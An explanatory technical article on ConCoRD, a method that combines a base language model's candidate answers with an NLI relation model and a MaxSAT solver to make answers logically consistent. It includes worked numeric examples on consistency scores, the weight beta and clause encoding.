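# Pairing a base model with a relation model to get logically coherent answers from language models

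## Why add a second model that checks answers against each other?

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, can answer a question and give a probability for its answer. It usually handles each question separately, so its answers to related questions can conflict. One remedy pairs a base model, which proposes candidate answers, with a relation model, which judges which of those answers support or exclude each other. A solver (optimisation software) then picks the combination that best fits both models' outputs. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gave the fullest account of this design and named it ConCoRD, for Consistency Correction through Relation Detection.

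The paper opens with an example from Macaw, a question-answering model from the Allen Institute for AI. It answered Yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and Yes to "Does a bird have feet?", but No to "Does a sparrow have feet?". If the second answer is about birds in general, the first two imply that a sparrow has feet, which contradicts the third. At least one of the three must then be wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing anything about sparrows.

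Ordinary testing doesn't detect this contradiction. A tester compares each answer with a key and reports the share that match, which here gives Macaw two out of three. A model that got the sparrow right but missed an unrelated question about the capital of Georgia would get the same score without contradicting itself. Macaw's own probabilities don't reveal the contradiction either, because it computes the probability of "No" on the third question from that question alone, without using its answers to the other two.

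A model can score well on a test and still answer inconsistently. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, tested a model that scored about 90% on a standard test of judging sentence pairs. They ran it on groups of three sentences where its first two judgements logically fixed the third, and in about 46% of the groups the third judgement contradicted the first two. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, answered 98.9% of logic questions correctly as first worded but got all five versions of a question right only 60.3% of the time.

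### Entailment and contradiction

To catch the sparrow error automatically, software has to recognise when one statement implies or contradicts another. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). The software is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns the pair one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that if two women are hugging each other, they are showing affection. The label is contradiction if the premise implies that the hypothesis is false, as when the premise is that someone is busy running a computer program and the hypothesis is that they are asleep. Every other pair is neutral, such as a premise that musicians are performing for us and a hypothesis that they are famous.

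Entailment runs in one direction, so "this is a sparrow" entails "this is a bird" but not the reverse. Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true, so the order doesn't matter. Models produce even the plainest contradictions, those between a statement and its own negation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a version of Meta's Llama 2 that answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

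People differ in how strictly they apply these labels, which matters for any system that relies on them. The dataset paper *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) asked annotators whether a hypothesis was very probably true of the scene, whereas an earlier, widely used dataset had asked whether it was definitely true. The labelling instructions in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) still use the looser standard, defining entailment as "most likely true given the premise". By that standard, "X is a bird" might well entail "X can fly", and a system that enforced this relation would make errors about penguins.

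People also disagree about how to label individual pairs. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators label each of 225 sentence pairs that an older dataset marked as neutral, and all five agreed on only 105 of them. Neutral pairs are probably harder than average, so disagreement across NLI in general is probably lower. The annotators mostly stayed confident when they disagreed, which suggests that some pairs have more than one defensible label.

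### Coherent answers can be false

Coherence is how well a set of answers fits together logically, whether or not they are true. "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Sweden" are coherent, and so are the false answers "Oslo is in Sweden" and "Oslo is not in Norway". In the work on ConCoRD, consistency is coherence measured against an explicit list of rules, so answers that obey nine of the ten rules that apply to them have a consistency of 0.9.

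Accuracy is the share of answers that match a key. Truthfulness is how far the answers are true of the world. A model that repeats a popular myth is untruthful on that point, even if the myth fits its other answers. In practice, researchers measure truthfulness as accuracy or as F1, which combines the share of a model's Yes answers that are right with the share of Yes questions it gets right. Mitchell and colleagues used F1 for their animal and plant questions because most of the correct answers were No. If 90 of 100 correct answers are No, a model that always answers No has 90% accuracy but an F1 of zero, because it gets none of the Yes questions right.

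A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out right, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a model that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim has support and 0.6 that the same claim lacks it, although the two should add up to 1.

Such a model could still pass a calibration test. Suppose there are twenty claims in two groups of ten, with seven supported claims in the first group and one in the second. When asked whether each claim is supported, the model gives 0.7 throughout the first group and 0.1 throughout the second, which matches the share of supported claims in each group. When asked whether each claim is not supported, it gives 0.6 for all twenty, which matches the overall share of unsupported claims, twelve in twenty. The model is perfectly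 calibrated on both questions, yet its two probabilities for each claim add up to 1.3 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, instead of 1.

Coherent answers can still be false. Suppose a model answers that a swallow is a fish, that it has gills and that it is not a bird. All three answers are false but consistent with each other, whereas the sparrow answers are mostly true but inconsistent. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), which describes the system on which ConCoRD builds, uses a model that makes the first two swallow errors as its running example.

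Philosophers also distinguish coherence from truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherence theorists typically hold that coherence can justify a belief, without claiming that it makes the belief true.

An incoherent set of answers must contain a mistake, but the incoherence doesn't show which answer is wrong. Changing any one of Macaw's three answers would remove the conflict. The system could deny that a sparrow is a bird, deny that birds have feet, or accept that sparrows have feet. Only the last change makes all three answers true, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer it. Choosing well requires evidence about which answers are likely to be right, and the obvious source is the base model's probabilities. If Macaw were 95% sure of the first answer, 90% sure of the second and 60% sure of the third (invented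 figures), the third would be the one to change.

### The consistency score

Both BeliefBank and ConCoRD measure consistency with a list of if-then rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". They first treat each question and answer as a statement, which the literature calls a belief. The word carries no claim about what goes on inside the model. A premise counts as believed if the model's answers affirm it, and a conclusion counts as denied if they reject it. The share of broken rules, written τ (tau), is then

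τ = (rules with a believed premise and a denied conclusion) ÷ (rules with a believed premise)

and the consistency score is 1 − τ. For the sparrow, with the single rule "if X is a bird, then X has feet", τ is 1 and the score is 0.

Suppose a model answers six questions about poodles. It affirms that a poodle is a dog, a mammal and an animal, and it denies that a poodle is a bird, has wings or has a tail. Five of the six answers are true. The table shows whether the answers satisfy five rules like those in BeliefBank.

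| Rule | Premise believed? | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If X is a dog, X is a mammal | Yes | Affirmed | Obeyed |
| If X is a mammal, X is an animal | Yes | Affirmed | Obeyed |
| If X is a dog, X is not a bird | Yes | Affirmed | Obeyed |
| If X is a dog, X has a tail | Yes | Denied | Broken |
| If X is a bird, X has wings | No | Does not matter | Not applicable |

Four rules apply and the answers break one, so τ = 1/4 = 0.25 and the consistency score is 0.75.

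The fifth rule stays out of the count for a reason that Li and colleagues, who introduced τ, spell out. In logic an if-then statement with a false premise is trivially true. A long list of rules about birds and fish would therefore make almost any set of answers about poodles look consistent. (Their version counts groups of examples with a broken rule, whereas Kassner and colleagues count the rules themselves, and ConCoRD follows them.)

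The consistency score can rise even when the answers become less accurate. In the same example, changing the tail answer to Yes raises the score to 1 and makes all six answers true. Changing "a poodle is a dog" to No also raises it to 1, because three of the four rules no longer apply and the answers satisfy the remaining one, but this increases the number of false answers from one to two. A rise in consistency is therefore weak evidence of a rise in truthfulness, and a study of a system like ConCoRD needs to report both.

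### Propose, relate, choose

ConCoRD works in three steps. First, the base model generates one or more candidate answers to each question in a batch, with a probability for each answer. Second, software rewrites each question and answer as a plain statement, and the relation model, usually an existing NLI model, compares the statements in pairs and predicts whether one entails or contradicts the other, with a confidence score. Third, the solver looks for the set of answers, one per question, that best fits both the base model's probabilities and the predicted relations. The system flips an answer when the solver chooses a different one from the base model's first choice.

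In ConCoRD, "base model" refers only to the model that proposes the answers. The term now often refers to a model that has finished its initial training on text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Macaw would not be a base model in this newer sense, because its developers had trained it further on about 400,000 question-answer pairs.

"Self-consistency" has two meanings. Mitchell and colleagues use it for answers to different questions that do not contradict one another, and Cheng and colleagues record the same usage. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) use it for asking a model the same question many times, letting it write out its reasoning each time, and keeping the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the term for this kind of majority vote. Such a vote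 would not necessarily remove the contradiction in the sparrow example. If Macaw gave its original answer to each question in most of forty samples, the vote would still return Yes, Yes and No.

In 2022, one of the two main alternatives to this design was to retrain the model so that it contradicted itself less. Li and colleagues had done this for NLI models by turning logical rules into penalties during training, which sharply reduced violations of those rules without lowering accuracy. But Mitchell and colleagues argued that many practitioners could not afford to retrain a very large model. Kassner and colleagues argued that retraining needs expensive data and may damage the model's performance on other tasks, and that earlier attempts had brought little or no gain in accuracy.

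The other alternative, which BeliefBank used, was to leave the model unchanged and check its answers against rules that people had collected in advance. This avoids retraining, but collecting the rules takes work, and rules about animals and plants don't help with questions about capital cities. ConCoRD instead used an NLI model to estimate the relations between answers as they came in. Neither the base model nor the NLI model needed further training, and the method required only a small set of examples to tune a few settings. Mitchell and colleagues also expected such a system to improve as better NLI models appeared.

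Adding a second model required extra computation for every batch of questions, and that model could itself be wrong. The model that failed on 46% of sentence groups in 2019 was an NLI model, the same general kind that ConCoRD uses to judge relations. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for such errors by treating each predicted relation as a weighted preference, which a sufficiently confident answer from the base model could outweigh.

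## What do the base model and the relation model each do?

In ConCoRD, the base model generates J candidate answers to each question in a batch of N and gives each candidate a probability. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?", and two candidates for each. The base model ranks Tbilisi first for both questions, which is correct only for Georgia, and ranks Kabul second for Afghanistan.

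ConCoRD then rescales the probabilities of each question's candidate answers so that they add up to 1. In an invented example, the base model's top two answers for the capital of Afghanistan are Tbilisi at 0.30 and Kabul at 0.20, which become 0.6 and 0.4. Raw probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 would give the same result, so the rescaled figures show how the candidates compare with each other, but not whether the base model gave any of them a high probability.

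### Why the candidates need to differ

ConCoRD can only return answers that the base model proposed. In one experiment the base model was LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures, and ConCoRD used its top two answers to each question. The correct answer was among them for 82.4% of the test questions, so even a perfect relation model and solver would have got the other 17.6% wrong.

A longer list of candidate answers helps only if the answers differ, and beam search, the usual way of generating them, often produces near-copies. It builds several answers at once, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it tries every possible next token for each partial answer and keeps the few highest-scoring results. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) points out that most of the finished answers tend to grow from the same partial answer, which makes them "only minor perturbations of a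 single sequence". Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for diversity to counter this.

In one of the paper's examples, a small model gave four candidates for the scientific name of the calf muscle: "The serratus calf muscle", "gastrocnemius muscle", "The serratus calfi" and "The serratus muscle". Three of these are variations on one wrong answer. Gastrocnemius is correct, but a shorter list might have missed it.

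More candidates also mean more comparisons. Ten questions with two candidates each give 180 pairs of answers to different questions. With four candidates each, they give 720. Reading every pair in both orders doubles these numbers. Mitchell and colleagues used two candidates for each question about pictures and four for each question from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from real users.

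### Turning answers into statements

NLI models learn from pairs of statements, and "What is the capital of Georgia? Tbilisi" isn't a statement. ConCoRD therefore uses a third, smaller model, the converter, to rewrite each question and candidate answer as one, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, tested whether converting each question and answer into a statement improves results. They used an NLI model to judge whether a source text supported a question-answering model's answers. Simply joining the question and answer gave worse results than converting them on every dataset. ConCoRD often compares two answers instead of an answer and a source text, so the benefit of conversion may be larger or smaller there.

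Converting a question and its answer into a statement is harder than it looks. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Demszky, Guu and Liang, 2018) gives the example "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's". To produce "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries", software has to work out that "where" belongs with "go" rather than "buy", and add "to" before "Trader Joe's".

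Demszky and colleagues collected about 100,000 examples of questions, answers and statements, most of them by paying people to correct the output of a rule-based program, and trained a neural network on them. Its output exactly matched one of three human-written statements in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset. Many of the mismatches were probably only differences in wording, because human raters scored the network's statements only slightly below human-written ones for completeness. But some mismatches changed the meaning. Given "When did Johnson crash into the wall?" and "halfway through the race", the network wrote "Johnson shot into the wall halfway through the race."

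Mitchell and colleagues made ConCoRD's converter by fine-tuning a T5 model, a general-purpose text model from Google, mostly on the same data. They compared its output on validation examples with the reference statements token by token and found an accuracy of 0.628. This figure probably understates how well the converter preserves meaning, since a correct statement in different words also scores badly.

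Even so, some of the converter's errors matter. One question was how Kuhn, the philosopher of science, viewed the history of science, and the answer was "competing paradigms or conceptual systems". The converter wrote that he viewed it "as a competing paradigm or conceptual system", which turns several paradigms into one. In the picture experiment, a bad conversion contributed to the wrong final answer, "background". The correct answer was "buildings", but the relation model didn't find the relations that could have corrected the error.

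### Labelling the relations

The relation model reads two statements in a fixed order and gives a probability to each possible label. ConCoRD keeps the most probable label along with its probability. Mitchell and colleagues used versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two language models that other researchers had already trained for NLI. ConCoRD works with four relations, each of which excludes different combinations of true and false:

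| Relation between A and B | Combination it excludes |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Forward entailment (A entails B) | A true and B false |
| Contradiction | Both true |
| Equivalence | One true and the other false |

In the capitals example, the relation model labels "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" and "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" as contradictory. Logic allows one city to be the capital of two countries, so the label depends on general knowledge about capitals, which the NLI model must have learned in training. "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan" is compatible with both candidate answers for Georgia.

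The order of a pair matters because entailment runs in only one direction. "This pet is a dog" entails "this pet is an animal." If ConCoRD recorded that entailment backwards, it would find a conflict between two correct answers about a cat, that it is an animal and that it is not a dog. The solver might then flip one of those answers to remove the false conflict.

The system detects equivalence by running the relation model on a pair of statements in both orders. If A entails B and B entails A, the two statements must be true or false together. For instance, the questions "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" might lead to the statements "The color of the horse is brown" and "The horse is brown". Each entails the other, so the system should accept both or neither.

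ConCoRD discards any of these relations whose probability is below the confidence threshold λ (lambda) before passing the rest to the solver. An NLI model with three labels always gives its top label a probability of at least 1/3, so setting λ to 1/3 keeps every relation, and raising it removes the less confident ones. The remaining relations keep their probabilities, which affect how heavily the solver weighs them.

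The best threshold varied between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues chose 0.873 for yes/no questions with the larger of two Macaw models, 0.772 for questions about pictures with ViLT, and 0.477 for Natural Questions with the largest T5 model. A contradiction with a probability of 0.80 would therefore count in the second and third cases but not in the first. They suggest that some tasks have more complex statements, which may make the relation model less reliable.

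The exact threshold, λ, may not matter much. In tests with ViLT, almost every value of λ allowed the same best gain in validation accuracy, as long as β (beta), which balances the influence of the base model and the relation model, was also adjusted.

ConCoRD also removes duplicate relations, keeping only the one with the highest weight. Duplicates could arise, for example, when the relation model predicts the same contradiction for both orderings of a pair of statements. Without this step, the solver might count one conflict twice.

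### Yes/no questions

For yes/no questions, ConCoRD takes only the answer Macaw chooses, so J, the number of candidate answers, is 1. Rescaling over a single candidate would always give a probability of 1, so the useful figure is presumably Macaw's probability for its chosen answer relative to the other option.

The converter always writes the statement as if the answer were Yes. If Macaw answers No to "Is it true that a poodle is a river?", the relation model still receives "A poodle is a river". ConCoRD records the No by negating the variable for this statement, so the answer counts as evidence that the statement is false.

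Mitchell and colleagues did this to give the relation model positive statements. It also keeps the relations independent of Macaw's answers. Suppose the relation model predicts that "a sparrow is a bird" entails "a sparrow has feet". Macaw affirmed the first and denied the second, the one combination the entailment excludes. The system can detect this contradiction without giving the relation model a sentence containing "not". For these questions, a flip changes a statement from true to false or the reverse.

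### Adding outside information

In ConCoRD, the relation model can compare the base model's answers with a context statement as well as with each other. A context statement is a sentence from outside the base model that the system treats as true. A person can write it, or software can retrieve or generate it. The solver can't reject the context statement, so any conflict with it counts against a candidate answer. This works even when a question has no related questions in the batch.

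One question from Natural Questions was "What was the first capital city of Australia?" The base model proposed Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney and Inverell, with Canberra as its first choice. Mitchell and colleagues added the sentence "Melbourne was the initial capital following the 1901 Federation of Australia", and ConCoRD switched to Melbourne. The added sentence supports Melbourne and conflicts with the other candidates. The base model didn't change, and it would presumably answer Canberra again without that sentence.

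New information can therefore change an answer without retraining, but only if the base model has proposed a suitable candidate. Another question was when an embryo implants, and the expected answer was "around 9 days after ovulation". The context statement included both 9 days and a range of 6 to 12 days. The candidates were "9 to 18 days", "between 6 and 12 days", "after the ovulation" and "on the 9th week". None matched the expected answer, and ConCoRD switched to one that scored worse than the base model's first choice.

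The context statement also has to make sense on its own. Chen and colleagues discuss a sentence about a television comedy that begins "The series focuses on" without naming the series. They trained a model to rewrite such sentences to stand alone, here by adding the title, *The Good Place*. Results were worse on every dataset without this step. At least one of ConCoRD's context statements had the same problem. It began "The series stars Freddie Highmore as Shaun Murphy".

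Even a clear and relevant sentence may not contain enough information to entail a correct answer. Chen and colleagues asked who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, and the question-answering model correctly answered Ted Danson. The source sentence said that Danson plays Michael but not that Michael is the bad guy, so their NLI model did not classify the sentence as entailing the answer. In ConCoRD, a sentence like this would not support a correct candidate.

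For each question, Mitchell and colleagues took the context, a sentence with information about the answer, from the document that the dataset already listed as the correct source. In ordinary use, a system would have to find this sentence itself, and a false one could push it towards a false answer because ConCoRD treats the context as true.

### What still needs labelled data

ConCoRD uses the base model and the relation model as they are, but it needs questions with known answers to tune λ and β and to choose the relation model. On these validation questions, RoBERTa worked best for yes/no questions and questions about pictures, with different NLI training data for each, and ALBERT worked best for Natural Questions.

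Tuning takes little compute because changing λ or β doesn't alter the base model's answers or the relation model's labels. For the yes/no questions, Mitchell and colleagues therefore stored and reused both. Labelling the relations took up to two hours with the largest NLI models. Trying 300 combinations of settings then took less than an hour on an ordinary processor.

They describe the validation set as small, but its size varied a great deal:

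| Task | Labelled questions for tuning | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about animals and plants | 1,072 | 12,636 |
| Questions about pictures | 123,746 | 6,751 |
| Natural Questions | 1,576 | 2,713 |

The tuning set for pictures was about eighteen times as large as the test set. The other two tasks suggest that about a thousand labelled questions can be enough, although pictures may need more.

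Mitchell and colleagues trained only the converter themselves. They used about 67,000 examples, and training took roughly 40 minutes on a single graphics card. About 61,000 examples came from Demszky and colleagues, and the rest came from half of the BeliefBank facts that also supplied the yes/no test questions. The other half went into the converter's validation set.

The converter only rephrases answers, so this overlap shouldn't have given the system the correct answers. But it probably made the conversions more reliable in the yes/no test than they would be for unfamiliar questions. Someone applying ConCoRD to medical or legal questions, for example, could reuse the converter without retraining it, but it would probably make more errors. They would still need labelled questions from that field to tune the settings.

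## How is the final set of answers chosen?

ConCoRD looks for the combination of answers with the highest score. The score is a product of terms called factors, each of which depends on one or a few answers. A factor graph records these factors and the answers each one depends on.

In the table, p is the base model's rescaled probability for a candidate answer, and r is the relation model's probability for a relation.

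| The factor covers | Its value |
|---|---|
| One candidate answer | p/(1 − p) if the combination includes it, 1 if not |
| All the candidates for one question | 1 if the combination includes exactly one of them, 0 otherwise |
| One relation | 1 if the combination respects it, 1 − r if the combination breaks it |

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p). An answer with a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and leaves the score unchanged. The odds are 9 at a probability of 0.9 and one ninth at 0.1.

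The factor for each question requires exactly one answer. A combination that gives Afghanistan two capitals, or none, has a factor of 0, so its whole score is 0. A violated relation can lower the score without ruling the combination out. If the relation model gives a contradiction between two answers a probability of 0.9, a combination that includes both has its score multiplied by 0.1, but its other factors can still make up for this. Relations between an answer and a context statement work the same way.

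### The Kabul example in numbers

Mitchell and colleagues' question about the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the base model gives Tbilisi 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and Atlanta 0.1 for Georgia. The relation model gives a probability of 0.9 to the contradiction between the two Tbilisi answers. (All these figures are invented.) The one-answer rule leaves four combinations:

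| Afghanistan | Georgia | Odds of the two answers | Relation factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.82 × 9 | 1 | 7.36 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.22 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.82 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.09 |

Without the relation, ConCoRD would choose Tbilisi for both countries, with a score of 11. The contradiction reduces that score to 1.10, so ConCoRD changes its answer for Afghanistan to Kabul. Changing Georgia's capital to Atlanta would also have removed the contradiction, but it would have lowered the score far more, because the base model had much higher confidence in Tbilisi for Georgia.

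Kabul would still win if the relation model were much less confident, because 11 × (1 − r) is less than 7.36 for any r above about 0.33. When the base model is close to undecided, even a doubtful relation can flip its answer, which is one reason to discard relations below the threshold λ before scoring.

### Dividing the influence with β

The base model and the relation model may not be equally reliable, so Mitchell and colleagues add the trade-off weight β, a number between 0 and 1. ConCoRD raises each odds factor to the power β and each relation factor to the power 1 − β. For a combination that obeys the one-answer rule, the full score is

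score = product of (p/(1 − p))^β over the chosen answers × product of (1 − r)^(1 − β) over the broken relations

At β = 0.5 both exponents are equal. The scores are then the square roots of those in the table above, and the ranking is the same. Other values of β can change it:

| Answers (Afghanistan, Georgia) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi, Tbilisi | 0.10 | 1.05 | 4.30 | **6.87** | **11.00** |
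| Kabul, Tbilisi | 1 | **2.71** | **4.94** | 6.03 | 7.36 |
| Tbilisi, Atlanta | 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Kabul, Atlanta | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

At β = 1 every relation factor becomes 1, so ConCoRD returns the base model's first choices. At β = 0 the base model's probabilities have no effect. Three combinations then tie, including Kabul and Atlanta, because none of them contains a contradiction.

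ConCoRD switches from Kabul back to Tbilisi at the value of β where the two best combinations have equal scores. Choosing Kabul multiplies the score by (0.82/1.22)^β, and choosing Tbilisi twice multiplies it by 0.1^(1 − β). Taking natural logarithms, the combination with Kabul has the higher score when 0.40 × β is less than 2.30 × (1 − β), which means β below about 0.85. Above that, ConCoRD keeps the base model's wrong answer despite the contradiction. The values of β that Mitchell and colleagues chose by tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.80, depending on the task and the model.

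β is hard to compare between tasks, partly because of how the odds interact with the one-answer rule. With two candidates whose probabilities add up to 1, choosing one means rejecting the other. If the preferred answer has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds of the alternative are (1 − p)/p. Dividing one by the other gives

(p/(1 − p))²

The score squares the ratio between the two probabilities, p/(1 − p), so it counts the base model's confidence gap twice. For Afghanistan, Tbilisi is 1.22 times as probable as Kabul, but the score favours it by 1.22 squared, or 1.49. If ConCoRD used plain probabilities instead of odds, the contradiction would outweigh the base model's preference up to a β of about 0.92 rather than 0.85.

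Yes/no questions don't have this double counting. Each has only one candidate, and the one-answer rule can't apply because it would force the system to keep every answer the base model gave. When Macaw answers Yes with probability p, accepting the statement contributes the odds p/(1 − p) and rejecting it contributes 1. When Macaw answers No, the two are swapped.

Suppose Macaw gives 95% confidence to the answer that a sparrow is a bird and 60% to the answer that it doesn't have feet, and the relation model gives 0.9 to the entailment from "is a bird" to "has feet". With both exponents set to 1, keeping both answers scores 19 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 2.85. Changing only the second answer, so that a sparrow has feet, scores 19, and changing only the first, so that a sparrow is not a bird, scores 1.5. ConCoRD therefore changes the answer about feet. The confidence ratio for that answer is 1.5, almost the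 same as for Tbilisi and Kabul, so a yes/no answer at 60% is about as hard to change as one of two candidates at 55%.

The effect is smaller with more than two candidates. If the top two of four candidates have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the first is 1.33 times as probable as the second, but the score favours it by a factor of 1.56. Tuning β separately for each task can make up for much of this, because only the ratio of β to 1 − β matters. In a batch that mixed yes/no questions with longer lists of candidates, a single β would give the same confidence gap a different weight from question to question.

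The number of relations also matters, because each broken relation multiplies the score again as if it were independent evidence. If a base model wrongly accepts that a whale has gills, has scales and lays eggs, ConCoRD may count three contradictions with "a whale is a mammal", even though all three answers could come from one underlying mistake.

### From products to weighted clauses

Checking every combination of answers is possible with two questions but not with many. For the yes/no task, ConCoRD solves one problem per animal or plant, with about 149 questions each on average. A problem with 149 questions has 2^149 combinations of Yes and No, or roughly 7 × 10^44. ConCoRD therefore turns the search into a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which efficient software exists.

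A MaxSAT problem is a set of clauses, each a list of conditions joined by "or". A clause holds if at least one of its conditions is true. Hard clauses must hold, while soft clauses have weights and can be broken. The solver looks for the assignment of true and false that minimizes the total weight of the broken soft clauses.

Logarithms turn ConCoRD's product into this form, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The combination with the largest product is also the one with the largest sum, and so the one that loses the least. Writing a and b for "the combination includes answer A" and "the combination includes answer B", the factors become these clauses:

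| Factor | Clause | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A, with p above 0.5 | a | β × ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| Answer A, with p below 0.5 | not a | β × ln((1 − p)/p) |
| One answer per question, from A and B | (a or b) and (not a or not b) | Hard |
| A contradicts B | not a or not b | −(1 − β) × ln(1 − r) |
| A entails B | not a or b | −(1 − β) × ln(1 − r) |
| A and B are equivalent | (not a or b) and (a or not b) | −(1 − β) × ln(1 − r) each |
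| Context statement C | c | Hard |

Clause weights must be positive, so an answer with a probability below 0.5, whose log odds are negative, needs the opposite clause. Equivalence needs two clauses, but a combination of answers can break only one of them, so the penalty applies once. The one-answer rule is a hard constraint because a combination that breaks it has a factor of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. For four candidates, the rule takes seven clauses, one requiring at least one answer and six each forbidding a different pair.

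With both exponents set to 1, the Kabul example has five soft clauses: Tbilisi for Afghanistan (weight 0.20), not Kabul (0.20), Tbilisi for Georgia (2.20), not Atlanta (2.20), and not Tbilisi for both (2.30). Choosing Tbilisi twice breaks only the last clause, so the total weight of broken clauses is 2.30. Choosing Kabul and Tbilisi breaks the first two, for a total of 0.40. The combinations with Atlanta have totals of 4.39 and 4.80. Kabul and Tbilisi has the lowest total, as before. The double counting is now easy to see, since switching to Kabul breaks two clauses of equal weight.

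The logarithms also affect how much weight near-certain answers get. *Improving Logical Consistency in Pre-Trained Language Models using Natural Language Inference*, a Stanford student project by Agarwal, Tew and Tzen that Mitchell mentored, used the probabilities themselves as weights. Each statement had a clause for it with weight p and a clause against it with weight 1 − p, so reversing an answer reduced the satisfied weight from these two clauses by 2p − 1, apart from a scaling constant similar to β.

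In one of their examples, Macaw assigned a probability of 99.98% to the American bison being a mammal and 82% to it being a bird. In the student version, the penalties for reversing these answers would be 1.00 and 0.64. With ConCoRD's log-odds, they are 8.52 and 1.51, before scaling by β. If nothing else changed, two contradictions with a probability of 0.9 would be enough to overturn the mammal answer in the student version, whereas ConCoRD would need four. Relation weights in ConCoRD also rise steeply near certainty, doubling from 2.30 to 4.61 when r rises from 0.9 to 0.99. ConCoRD therefore depends more on whether the difference between "fairly sure" and "almost certain" is meaningful in both models.

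### What the RC2 solver does

ConCoRD gives the clauses to RC2, a MaxSAT solver that Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva introduced in *RC2* (2019). RC2 won both the weighted and unweighted categories of the main track in a 2018 competition for MaxSAT solvers. It repeatedly calls a SAT solver, a simpler program that only determines whether a set of clauses can all hold at once.

According to the documentation of PySAT, the Python toolkit that includes RC2, RC2 first checks whether all the clauses, hard and soft, can hold at once. If they can't, the SAT solver returns a core, which is a group of soft clauses that can't all hold given the hard ones. Any solution must break at least one clause in the core, so RC2 adds the smallest weight in the core to a running total and subtracts it from the weight of every clause in the core. It then relaxes the problem to allow one of those clauses to break,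 and checks again.

In the Kabul example, the first core could be Tbilisi for Afghanistan, Tbilisi for Georgia, and not Tbilisi for both. The smallest weight is 0.20, so the total becomes 0.20 and the clause for Tbilisi in Afghanistan drops out. The remaining clauses still conflict. If Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia and can't be the capital of both countries, Afghanistan's capital must be Kabul, which breaks "not Kabul" and adds another 0.20. On the third call, the SAT solver finds an assignment that works, Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia, with a total of 0.40.

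The running total never exceeds the weight of the clauses violated by the best solution, so when RC2 finds an assignment whose violated clauses add up to that total, no other assignment can do better. Mitchell and colleagues call ConCoRD's solution approximate, perhaps because of the time limits they set, but RC2 returns an exact optimum for the clauses it receives if it has time to finish.

No known method solves every MaxSAT problem quickly, but ConCoRD's problems were mostly easy:

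| Task | Average solve time per question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Under 4 ms | 30 s |
| Questions about pictures | Under 1 ms | 10 s |
| Natural Questions | Under 20 ms | None |

Mitchell and colleagues introduced the limits because RC2 couldn't solve one batch efficiently. For Natural Questions, solving took less than a tenth of the time needed to run the base model and the relation model, so most of the extra computation there comes from comparing the statements.

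Solving isn't always this fast. Agarwal and colleagues ran a different solver, part of a program called Z3, on batches of 100 statements and stopped it after one minute if it hadn't finished. They kept every relation with a probability of at least 0.2, while ConCoRD's threshold for yes/no questions was above 0.85. ConCoRD's higher threshold probably left RC2 with far fewer clauses, although the two solvers may also differ in speed.

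### Entailment correction

A combination of answers violates an entailment only if it accepts the premise and rejects the consequence, so rejecting a premise satisfies all of its entailments. A statement with many consequences can therefore be rejected because of one false consequence, and its true consequences don't count in its favor.

Suppose a base model is 80% sure that a penguin is a bird and 95% sure that it can't fly, and the relation model gives 0.9 to the entailment from "is a bird" to "can fly". With both exponents set to 1, the three best combinations are:

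| Combination | Score |
|---|---|
| A bird that can't fly | 4 × 19 × 0.1 = 7.6 |
| Not a bird, and can't fly | 19 |
| A bird that can fly | 4 |

ConCoRD would choose the answer that a penguin is not a bird. Suppose the relation model also predicts that being a bird entails having feathers, a beak and seven other features, and the base model correctly answers that a penguin has all nine. These entailments have a factor of 1 whether or not the penguin is a bird, so they don't change the ranking.

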